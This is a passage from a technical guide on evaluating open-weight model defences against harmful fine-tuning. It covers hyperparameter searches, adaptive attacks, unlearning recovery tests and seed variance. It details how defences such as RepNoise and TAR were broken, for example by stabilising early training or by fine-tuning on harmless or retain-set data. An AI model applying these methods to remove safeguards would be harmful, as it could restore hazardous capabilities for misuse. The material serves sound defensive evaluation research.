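Harmfulness jumped under a 20% limit on capability loss, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and the search method may be part of the reason. Optuna maximised only harmfulness, and the team applied the limit afterwards, so many of the 40 trials could have gone to settings that ruined the model. A search that accounted for capability loss from the start might find a more harmful model within the 10% limit, so the published worst cases are probably too low.

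But chance can make an attack look stronger than it is. The team measured capability on 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a model that scores 45%. The limit on capability loss allows that model to lose 4.5 points. With 40 trials to choose from, the winner may have met the limit by luck, so a study should test its finalists again on new questions.

The team also tried two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack.

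| Attack | Larger model | Worst case | Worst case for the 8B model in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The larger models did no better, even though they faced a smaller search and the LoRA attacks on them used only 64 harmful examples, compared with 1,350 in the main experiments. However, neither model had a special defence, and a higher score may partly reflect more competent answers rather than weaker refusals.

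### A wide search of short attacks

TamperBench covers learning rates that differ by up to a factor of 1,000, and it varies the schedule, the chat format and the size of the LoRA matrices. But no run lasts more than 1,024 steps. At 16 examples per step, the longest run makes about 12 passes over its 1,350 examples. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues instead used four runs of about 10,000 steps each. Their attacks could reveal a safeguard that fails only after many steps, while TamperBench is better at revealing one that fails only at an unusual learning rate. A defence could pass both tests and still fail against a long attack with unusual settings.

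The short runs hardly matter for the undefended models, because the attacks had already succeeded. They matter more for a defence that seems to help, such as TAR, whose remaining advantage might disappear in a longer run. The search also included only two schedules, and neither appears to match the one Qi and colleagues used to make their attack on TAR reliable.

The search was sparse even within its range. The LoRA attacks had six possible run lengths, two schedules, three chat formats and four matrix sizes, which makes 144 combinations, not counting the learning rate. Forty trials can cover fewer than a third of them. The dataset, batch size and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) stayed the same.

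### Setting the range

The undefended control is a starting point for choosing the range of attack settings. The range should include several settings at which the attack makes the control harmful but leaves it useful.

The undefended control gives only the minimum range to search, because a defence may change which attack settings work rather than stop them all from working. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a new search on every defended model instead of reusing the best settings for the undefended one.

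A team should also look at where the best setting lies. Suppose it tries four learning rates on a defended model, written here as multiples of the lowest, and gets these scores:

| Learning rate | Harmfulness | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.34 | 4% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the defence passes. But harmfulness is highest at 30, the top of the range, and capability has barely fallen, so a higher rate might work better for the attacker. The team adds rates of 100 and 300. At 100, harmfulness reaches 0.61 with an 8% loss of capability, and the defence fails. At 300, the model loses 45% of its capability, so there is no reason to go higher. A learning-rate range is wide enough when the lowest value has almost no effect and the highest ruins the model.

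Each rate in the table is about three times the one before. Equally spaced rates would waste most of the search, because ten of them between 1 and 300 would include only one below 30.

The edge rule also applies to the amount of data, although the budget may run out before the best value falls inside the range searched. If the best run is the longest, the team should apply the stopping rule for training steps before reporting a result.

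Widening every setting would take too much compute, and some settings matter much more than others. In a separate experiment with 70 LoRA trials per variant, Hossain and colleagues added two more optimisers to the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best attacks still used the original optimiser and were no more harmful than before. When they instead increased the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples, the best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. They tested only one undefended model, and the choice of optimiser might matter more against a defended one.

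Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that exhaustive testing is computationally prohibitive and that researchers don't yet know which attack settings a test needs and which are redundant. Until they do, each team will need small pilot experiments to decide which settings to vary.

### How many trials are enough?

The answer depends on how rare the successful settings are. If a share $p$ of the settings in the range would break the defence, then $n$ settings chosen at random all miss with probability

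$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 10% of the attack settings break a defence, 40 random trials will miss all of them only 1.5% of the time. If 2% do, 40 trials will miss all of them 45% of the time. A defence could therefore pass a 40-trial test by making successful settings rare, without removing them.

An attacker can respond by trying more settings. If $p$ is 2%, 149 random trials have a 95% chance of including at least one success. They would cost about $6,300 at $42 each, the earlier estimate for the longest attack in Deep Ignorance. A claim that covers attackers with $20,000 therefore has to cover an attacker who runs all 149. The number of trials should depend on the budget in the claim, and 40 is enough only if there is good evidence that further trials would add little.

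A plot of the best score so far against the number of trials provides some of that evidence. Suppose a team runs 40 random settings and the best scores 0.7. If ten of the 40 settings score 0.7 and the rest score 0.2, a random ten of them will include a success 96% of the time, so the average curve is almost flat after ten trials. If only one setting scores 0.7, a random 20 will include it only half the time, and the average curve is still rising at 40. The team then has good reason to think it missed a stronger attack setting.

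The team can get a smooth curve by averaging over many random orders of the same trials, which requires no extra training. This doesn't work for a program such as Optuna, because each setting it tries depends on earlier results. For Optuna, the team can repeat the whole search from a different starting point and check whether it reaches a similar score.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* directly measures how much a smaller search misses, though for an attack that involves no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried 96 settings of this attack on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. The table shows the attack's percentage success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

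| Requests | Defence | 1 random setting | 20 random settings | All 96 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 39 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 19 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 49 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 56 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | 66 | 77 |

SEAM looks excellent on all three sets when the attacker tries one random setting, but it fails on most requests when the attacker searches all 96. Twenty random settings recovered between 51% and 86% of the full search's success rate. The six ratios average about two thirds, although the paper's text gives 60%.

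These figures may not carry over to fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav counted a request as a success if any setting they tried produced a harmful answer, so settings that worked on different requests could all add to the total. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually picks one final version, so another setting helps only if it improves on the best so far. A fine-tuning search might therefore level off after fewer settings, but nobody seems to have measured this for a defended model.

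Choosing the settings on a separate set of requests worked better than choosing at random. Ten settings picked this way recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. But the setting that scored best on the separate set could do poorly by itself. For SEAM on HarmBench, it succeeded on 8% of requests, while the five that scored best together succeeded on 90%. A team that uses a low-compute test to narrow its search should keep several candidates.

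### A staged search for limited compute

A team that wants to test many settings and also run long attacks can start with short runs and continue only with the most promising settings. Machine-learning engineers use a similar method, known as successive halving, to tune ordinary models. One possible design looks like this:

| Stage | Settings | Steps per run | Runs per setting | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
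| Screening | 40 | 250 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Selection | 8 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Final attack | 2 | 10,000 | 5 | 100,000 |
| **All stages** | | | | **118,000** |
| Full grid, for comparison | 40 | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000,000 |

The staged search takes about 6% of the steps needed to run every setting at full length. At $42 per 10,000 steps, it costs about $500 instead of $8,400. Each final setting gets five runs because a single run can fail by chance.

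As in the doubling test, every run restarts from the released weights, with its schedule stretched to the length of the run. Continuing the old runs instead would save at most 4,000 of the 118,000 steps.

The final attack takes up 85% of the steps, so doubling the screening stage to 80 settings raises the total by only 10,000 steps, or about 8%.

The main danger of screening is that the team discards a setting that starts slowly but eventually reaches the highest harmfulness. For example, setting A might reach a harmfulness of 0.20 after 250 steps and level off at 0.35, while setting B is still at 0.03 after 250 steps but would reach 0.60 after 8,000. Screening at 250 steps keeps A and drops B, so the study reports 0.35 instead of 0.60.

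Screening after 250 steps could realistically eliminate attacks that start slowly but become strong later. Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness doesn't always rise steadily during an attack, so an early ranking may not last. Low learning rates will tend to be eliminated in screening because they change the model less in 250 steps, even though they may do less damage to its capability in a long run. If a defence delays every attack by 500 steps, all 40 settings will look equally weak after 250, so the choice of eight will be close to random.

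As a precaution, the team can run the same 250-step screening on the undefended control. If the attack works on the control but every score on the defended model is close to zero, the screening runs are too short to rank the settings. The team should then lengthen them, and extending them to 1,000 steps would add 30,000 steps in total. It can also reserve some of the eight places for different kinds of attack, such as the best LoRA setting and the best low-learning-rate setting, even if other settings score higher.

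The team can also do full-length runs of a few of the 32 settings it dropped after screening. Three such runs add 30,000 steps. If eight of the 32 are late winners, meaning settings that lose in screening but win at full length, three chosen at random will include at least one 59% of the time. If there is only one late winner, the chance is 9%. The extra runs can show that late winners are common, but they can't rule out a rare one.

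The numbers of settings and steps in this design are a judgement, and nobody has yet validated the design for tampering. A good test would be to run the full grid once on a small defended model and check how often the staged search picks a setting close to the best. This would cost roughly $1,200 for a model with 1 billion parameters, at the same prices. If the early and late rankings were unrelated, teams would do better to spend the money on running fewer settings at full length.

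### Why someone else should run the search

Developers usually adjust a defence until it survives the attacks they test it with. If they then report results against those same attacks, the defence will look stronger than it is, even if everyone is honest.

In a TamperBench experiment, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of a deliberately weak LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against that one setting, then ran new searches against the tuned models. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences. Reporting only the weak attack would have made Booster look effective when it gave almost no protection against a stronger one.

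An outside team either doesn't know which settings the developers used for tuning or can deliberately choose others. TamperBench contrasts developers' claims of thousands or tens of thousands of steps with the several hundred in outside tests. It takes this comparison from Casper and colleagues, who give the developers' figures in training examples and only the outside figures in steps.

At 32 examples per step, 300 steps process 9,600 examples, which is already "thousands", so the gap may look enormous only because both figures are put in steps. The general comparison therefore can't show whether developers overstate their results, or by how much. Cases where an outside team attacked the same released model are better evidence, and the clearest are Qi and colleagues' tests of RepNoise and TAR.

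Outside teams can also be biased, because a broken defence makes a more interesting paper than a failed attack, and they may rebuild a defence badly. Using the developers' released weights avoids the second problem, and the undefended control and the capability limit make it harder to exaggerate a success. Qi and colleagues also checked their work with the developers of both defences, and at the TAR team's request they used the corrected version of its model for most tests.

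An evaluation can also be only partly independent. Two of TamperBench's authors developed CRL, which an earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues named Triplet and called "a leading alignment-stage defense". The later version of the paper drops this description and concludes that current defences largely fail against a search. Both statements can be true, since the best of several weak defences still leads the others, but the earlier abstract could have given readers a much more favourable impression.

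A developer can make outside testing easier by publishing the defended weights, the undefended control and the full list of settings it tried, including those it used to tune the defence. The outside team should choose its own search range and number of trials before it sees the developer's results. A staged search costs around $500 for a model of 7 billion parameters, which most university groups can afford.

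## What should the attacker be assumed to know?

Even a large search of attack settings covers only the attacks the team thought to include, which depends on what they know about the defence. Qi and colleagues designed their most reliable attack on TAR after working out why weaker ones had failed. A study should therefore state what its simulated attacker knows, just as it states the attacker's budget.

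### Five kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge | What the attacker gains | When is it realistic to withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model itself, with unlimited private experiments | Never, once the developer has published them |
| The defence method | An idea of where the protection comes from and where it may stop | Only while the method is unpublished and hard to guess |
| The defence's code and training data | A way to rebuild the defence and practise on copies | While the developer keeps them private |
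| Suitable attack data | Material that teaches or brings back the behaviour | For restricted or specialist subjects, and for attackers without expertise |
| The test questions | A higher score without more ability | Always |

A team should always keep the test questions out of the attack data. Somebody who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from a high WMDP score, and training on the questions would raise the score without making the model more useful.

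Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, made a similar list for image classifiers. Their list includes the random choices that some defences make each time the classifier runs. One defence they broke rebuilds each picture from patches of clean pictures, and they note that it may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it does this. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep such details secret, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because the model runs on the attacker's computer.

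### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The only secret should be the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change. Many people have to know a method to use it, so it tends to leak, and replacing a method takes far longer than replacing a key.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The principle applies even more strongly to open-weight models, which have no key. Everyone downloads the same file, and if the defence depends on a secret that later comes out, the developer can't change the copies people already have. RepNoise and TAR have nothing left to keep secret, because their methods, code and defended weights have all been published. Athalye and colleagues argue that a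 convincing test should let the attacker know at least the architecture (how the layers fit together) and the training algorithm.

A company that describes its safeguard in one vague sentence keeps the method secret, at least for a while. But an attacker can study how the weights respond to training, and may have few methods to guess from. Zloczower and colleagues fitted fifteen published defences into four templates, so an attacker facing an undisclosed defence could try the likely weakness of each template in turn.

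The principle allows a developer to keep a collection of hazardous documents private. There are good reasons to do so, and it may slow attackers down. But the developer shouldn't claim that the safeguard resists tampering if it would fail once someone else assembled a similar collection.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is final, using whatever the attacker knows about it. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the evaluator has to design a new one. Researchers learned why this matters from a decade of work on image classifiers.

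Most attacks on an image classifier follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018 and that supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. This stopped the usual attacks, but the classifier was still just as easy to fool for anyone who could find the right changes another way.

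The seven defences spoiled the gradient in three ways, and the team found a way around each.

- Some put the image through a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step forwards, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some added randomness, so that one gradient was a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many random draws.
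- Some used such a long chain of computation that the gradient exploded or shrank to nothing. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it appeared to keep accuracy at 80% under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that training on adversarial examples achieves without the encoding. The developers' own results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure. Images designed to fool a different classifier had lowered accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access had lowered it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge, so the attack with full access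 should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this kind and cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs. They argue that the five signs can't serve as a conclusive test. A warning sign is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

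Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, every one was much weaker than its developers had reported, and most were no better than no defence.

Tramèr's team used only well-known techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how it should change. The team instead read each paper and its source code, guessed what the defence depended on, tested the guess and revised it. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Because the team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, its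 success against all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. But each defence had passed peer review at a major conference, and all but one of the groups of developers contacted replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

This history also shows a limit of automated searches such as TamperBench. Nobody redesigns the attack during the search after studying the defence, so a defence can survive because the attack has a weakness that no choice of settings would fix.

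### Why some attacks on TAR failed

Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size at every step for two of the original attack settings that often failed against TAR. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss rose sharply. The team suspects that these gradients changed the weights so much that they damaged the model, which would then have scored badly regardless of what knowledge remained in its weights.

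Their more reliable attack fixed this simply, by making the start of training more stable. Most of the spike disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. They cautiously conclude that TAR may depend on training being unstable at the start. Like the broken image defences, TAR seems to have interfered with the attacker's optimisation more than it changed what the model could do.

An evaluator should find out why an attack failed before crediting the defence. One good way is to compare the attack's training curves with those of the undefended control. If the loss on the attack's own training text never falls, the attack hasn't trained the model, and its failure is weak evidence about what the model knows. If the loss falls just as it does for the control and the model still can't answer the test questions, the defence has passed a fairer test. Machine-learning engineers routinely deal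 with unstable training, so a defence that depends on instability will mostly stop attackers who don't check their training curves.

Keeping the method secret would have done little to protect TAR from this attack. The spike appears when someone trains the public weights, so an attacker who had never heard of TAR could have seen it and tried the same remedy.

### Training on data that shouldn't help

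Most test attacks use text on the forbidden subject, but attackers without such text may still succeed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. They did this with two sets of examples, one of questions and answers in which the assistant takes on a new persona, and one from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. A previous study had picked out those Alpaca examples because they tend to weaken safety training, so 100 random ones might do less damage. But anyone can obtain the selected examples, so restricting access to harmful data wouldn't stop this attack.

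TAR had a similar problem. Qi and colleagues trained the model only on its retain set, the text its developers had used to preserve its other abilities, and it largely recovered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They argue that training on unrelated text shouldn't have restored the hazardous knowledge if it had been removed. But the first version of the retain set contained some biology text, which could have retaught the model part of the subject. The result is much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge if the attack used the cleaned version.

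Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also improve a model that never had the knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues took their 3-billion-parameter protein model, which had seen no viral proteins, and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, compared with 82% when the training also included viral measurements. On a separate set of viral tests with no close relatives in the training data, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap without viral measurements and 51% with them.

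The filtered model had probably become better at predicting mutations in general, since it can't have had hidden viral knowledge from its original training. This further training also helped the unfiltered model, which finished 0.091 ahead. The gap was about 0.116 at the start, so on this fairer comparison only about a fifth of it closed. Any test of harmless data should therefore give the undefended control the same training, or the team may mistake general improvement for recovery.

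Maiwald and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacked part of the relevant data by removing retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, from the attack data. Retroviruses made up only 3% of the sequences but accounted for about 78% of the drop in the largest model's performance on viral sequences when all viral proteins were filtered out. The models still regained their performance on the other viruses with about the same amount of compute. This suggests that the original attack did not succeed with little compute only because retroviruses were easy to relearn.

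This doesn't show whether performance on retroviruses would return without retrovirus data. The team left retroviruses out when scoring proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the average for mutation effects combined three retrovirus tests with 42 others. A separate score for retroviruses would be needed to answer the question. There is some reason to expect that score to stay low, because in models with 650 million parameters, filtering out some viral families mostly harmed predictions for those families and had little effect on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for people who want to control access to dangerous data, because an attacker would need data on the particular family, and a large collection on other viruses might not be a good substitute.

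### Has the attack revived old knowledge or taught something new?

If the evaluator tests a model on the same facts the attacker trained it on, the test can't show whether the model already knew them or learned them from the attack. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) solved this by splitting the facts the developer removes into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The attacker trains the model on $T$, and the evaluator tests it on $V$. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in $T$ doesn't help the model guess those in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ recovers, the model must still have had the answers.

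Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct year, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the model had learned 1949, nobody could tell from the weights after unlearning.

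They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that overlapped. In each case the attacker trained on 628 questions and the evaluator tested 157 others, and they repeated this with a second split. They measured success as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same training}}.$$

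For knowledge from the model's original training, every method that left its other abilities largely intact had a recovery rate of at least 88%, so most of the knowledge was still there. This figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that guesses among four options already gets 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the attacked one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 80% of the accuracy above guessing would have returned.

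To check that the facts in a split could be independent, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for random names. A model that had not seen the birthdays before was trained on $T$ and scored at most 31.2% on $V$, not far above guessing. Next they taught the birthdays to a model and had it unlearn them. RMU still failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to guessing. Facts learned in a short extra round of training may be easier to erase than those from the original training, so invented facts may make an unlearning method look better than it is. They work well for checking independence, but a team should test real knowledge as well.

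Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack could find knowledge they knew the model still had. They taught the model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%. Against RepNoise, after a wide search of settings, the attack did as well as the same training did on the original model.

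A team with a model trained without the subject can use it to measure new learning directly. All scores in this invented example are for $V$.

| Model | Before training on $T$ | After training on $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 65% |
| Never taught the subject | 27% | 32% |

The third model gained five points, from leaks between the two sets or from practice with the exam format. The unlearned model ended 33 points above it and the original 40 points above it, so about 83% of the original's advantage survived unlearning. Without the third model, the team would have attributed the unlearned model's whole rise from 27% to 65% to hidden knowledge.

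A low score on $V$ doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on $T$ might reveal nothing about $V$. The split also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't break up into independent facts. But it matches a realistic attacker quite well, someone who knows part of a subject and wants the model to supply the rest.

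### A ladder of attackers

A study can test the effect of knowledge by giving it to the attacker one piece at a time. The table shows a possible sequence of four knowledge levels, with invented harmfulness scores for three defences, D, E and F. All scores meet the capability condition, and the threshold $\phi$ is 0.5.

| Rung | What the attacker has | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights only | The weights, standard tools and general public data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
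| 2. Subject data | Also data on the harmful subject, but none from the developer | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 3. Method | Also a full description of the defence, and an attack designed for it | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4. Full knowledge | Also the code, settings and data used to build the defence | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Defences D, E and F look the same at the first level of attacker knowledge, but only D resists the attack at every level. E fails once the attacker knows the method, so most of its protection comes from secrecy. F fails once the attacker has suitable data, whatever they know about the method.

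The team should use the same compute, number of trials and test questions on each rung, so that the scores differ only because of knowledge. An adaptive attack takes more thought than a standard one, so the team should also record the hours it spent on each rung. Someone on a higher rung can repeat any attack from a lower one, so the true worst case can never fall on the way up:

$$H_1 \le H_2 \le H_3 \le H_4.$$

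If the measured scores fall when the attacker knows more, the attack at the higher knowledge level is too weak, as the attack on thermometer encoding was. The team should use the better score from the lower level for the higher level too, and then find out why the attack with more knowledge did worse.

Attackers may not gain knowledge in this order. An engineer may understand a defence perfectly but know no biology. If the method and the data both seem to matter, the team can add a test in which the attacker knows the method but has only general data.

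Published attacks can be placed roughly on the ladder. The attack that undid RepNoise with 100 harmless examples belongs on the first rung, though choosing the examples took some expertise. Zloczower and colleagues used harmful data but deliberately avoided tailoring their attack to any defence, so it sits near the second rung. The attack that used TAR's retain set belongs on the fourth because it needed the developers' own data. A successful attack on a low rung is worse for the defence because more people could have carried it out.

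### Does full knowledge overstate the danger?

A hobbyist with a downloaded model is unlikely to read the research paper, rebuild the defence and examine gradient curves. Testing every defence only against a fourth-rung attacker could make a defence that stops most people look worthless.

The solution is to report both ends of the ladder. The difference, $H_4 - H_1$, measures how much of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance. It is 0.10 for D and 0.51 for E. A developer who mainly worries about casual misuse can reasonably value E, but a claim about catastrophic misuse should be based on the fourth rung, since one well-informed person can share an altered model with everyone else.

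Protection that depends on the attacker's ignorance also tends to weaken over time. E's score on the first rung stops describing casual users once somebody turns the adaptive attack into a free tool, because those users can then run it without understanding it. The developer should therefore date any claim based on a lower rung and test again when relevant attacks or data appear.

The strongest assumption about the attacker's knowledge can be unrealistic if it includes something no attacker could obtain, such as a restricted collection of hazardous documents. The team should then also report results for an attacker who has to use the best public substitute. If the defence holds against that attacker but fails against one who has the documents, its protection depends on keeping them out of circulation, and the developer should say so in the claim.

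A good score on the fourth rung still depends on who designed the attack. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke had already survived what their developers considered an adaptive attack. Full access to the code helps little if the evaluator only reruns an existing attack, so a fourth-rung evaluation needs someone with the time and incentive to work out how this particular defence could fail.

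## How many random seeds does a claim need?

Two runs of the same attack on the same weights can end very differently. Training software randomly chooses some settings, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the small matrices that LoRA adds, and a number called the seed determines those choices. An attacker who dislikes a result can change the seed and run the attack again. Running each attack once in a study shows only one of the possible outcomes.

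### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

The original test code for RepNoise contained no randomness. It presented the training examples in a fixed order, and the attacked model always chose the most probable next token. Anyone who reran the code would get the published scores, so the results looked more dependable than they were.

Qi and colleagues turned on data shuffling and ran each attack five times with different seeds. They used the same released weights, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

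They also repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks, again five times each. All three use full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. The defended model starts at about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, and the undefended one scores about 70%.

| Original attack on TAR | Result the developers reported | Best of five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples per step, constant learning rate | Complete failure | Over 60% |
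| 64 examples per step, constant learning rate | Partial recovery, about 45% | Over 60% |
| 64 examples per step, 30-step warm-up | Complete failure | Over 60% |

The biology test has 1,273 questions, so its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the choice of questions can't explain a 35-point gap. Repeating the attacks was also cheap. Qi and colleagues estimate that each run of these three attacks takes 0.4 to 0.9 exaFLOPs, or $1.50 to $3 at the earlier price of $3.30 per exaFLOP.

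TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but a later step in the software could put the examples back in a fixed order and replace the user's seed with a default. A team that set five different seeds could have got five copies of one run and mistaken the matching results for robustness. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the dataset before loading it. A simple check is to log the order of the first few hundred examples in each run and confirm that the orders differ.

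### A different program for the same attack

Running an attack with different seeds measures the variation in only one implementation. Switching to Hugging Face's trainer made Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR more consistent, as it had for RepNoise. In the RepNoise test, they had also fixed a mistake in the original attack, which computed its loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that brings the examples in a batch to equal length). The new version computed it only on the harmful answers.

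Besides changing the trainer, the new version sampled the attacked model's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. This hardly matters for the verdict on RepNoise, because an attacker can make all of these changes at once. But a count of failed seeds applies only to one implementation of an attack, so a team should try a second implementation before trusting the count.

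Another flaw in the original RepNoise test was that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for the attack and for training the defence. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with separate attack and test questions, and the defended model still ended up about as harmful as the undefended one.

### Three seeds can reverse a ranking

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, had the same problem when they compared RepNoise with BECON, their own defence. BECON is meant to leave the model in a state from which harmful training makes slow progress. Their main comparison used one seed, and RepNoise did clearly better under two of the attacks. They then ran those two attacks with two more seeds. The table shows the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as harmful.

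| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes over the data | RepNoise | 16 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| 20 passes over the data | BECON | 27 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 10 | 46 | 42 | 33 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

RepNoise was ahead only with the first seed, the one in the main comparison. At the higher learning rate, both defences have a mean of 33%, but RepNoise's worst run is 12 points more harmful than BECON's. RepNoise's three runs scored 10%, 46% and 42%, so none was close to the mean.

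Undefended models vary from run to run too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs per model with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. If a study runs its defended model and its control once each, a difference of 0.09 between them could be due to chance.

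### What do five failures prove?

Call a run a success if the attacked model crosses the harmfulness threshold $\phi$ and meets the capability condition. Suppose that each run of a given attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. As with random attack settings, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 10%, a study that runs the attack once will miss the weakness nine times out of ten. An attacker who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

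A study doesn't know $p$ and has to infer it from the results. If all $n$ runs fail, $p$ may be zero, or the team may have been unlucky. The usual approach is to rule out any value of $p$ that would make $n$ failures in a row less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Putting this bound into the first formula gives the highest chance of success that the evidence leaves open for an attacker with $k$ attempts:

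$$1-(1-p_{\text{upper}})^k = 1-0.05^{k/n}.$$

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on $p$ | Attacker's chance in ten attempts, if $p$ is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.75% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

So five failures could come from an attack that never works, or from one that works almost half the time and would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts.

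The last column is a ceiling, and the true chance may be much lower. A different calculation avoids guessing at $p$. If the study runs an attack $n$ times and an attacker runs exactly the same attack $k$ times, each of the $n+k$ runs is equally likely to turn out the most harmful. The attacker's best run therefore beats the study's best with probability

$$\frac{k}{n+k}.$$

If a study runs an attack with five random seeds and an attacker runs the same attack with ten others, there is a 67% chance that the attacker's most harmful result will exceed the study's. The difference may be small, but a study with few seeds will probably underestimate the worst case.

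The scores contain more information than a count of failures. Five runs between 0.08 and 0.11 are more reassuring than five between 0.08 and 0.45, even if none reaches a threshold of 0.5. But extrapolating from a narrow range is safe only if the scores vary smoothly, and none of RepNoise's three runs at the higher learning rate scored between 10% and 42%. The bound on $p$ is weak because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

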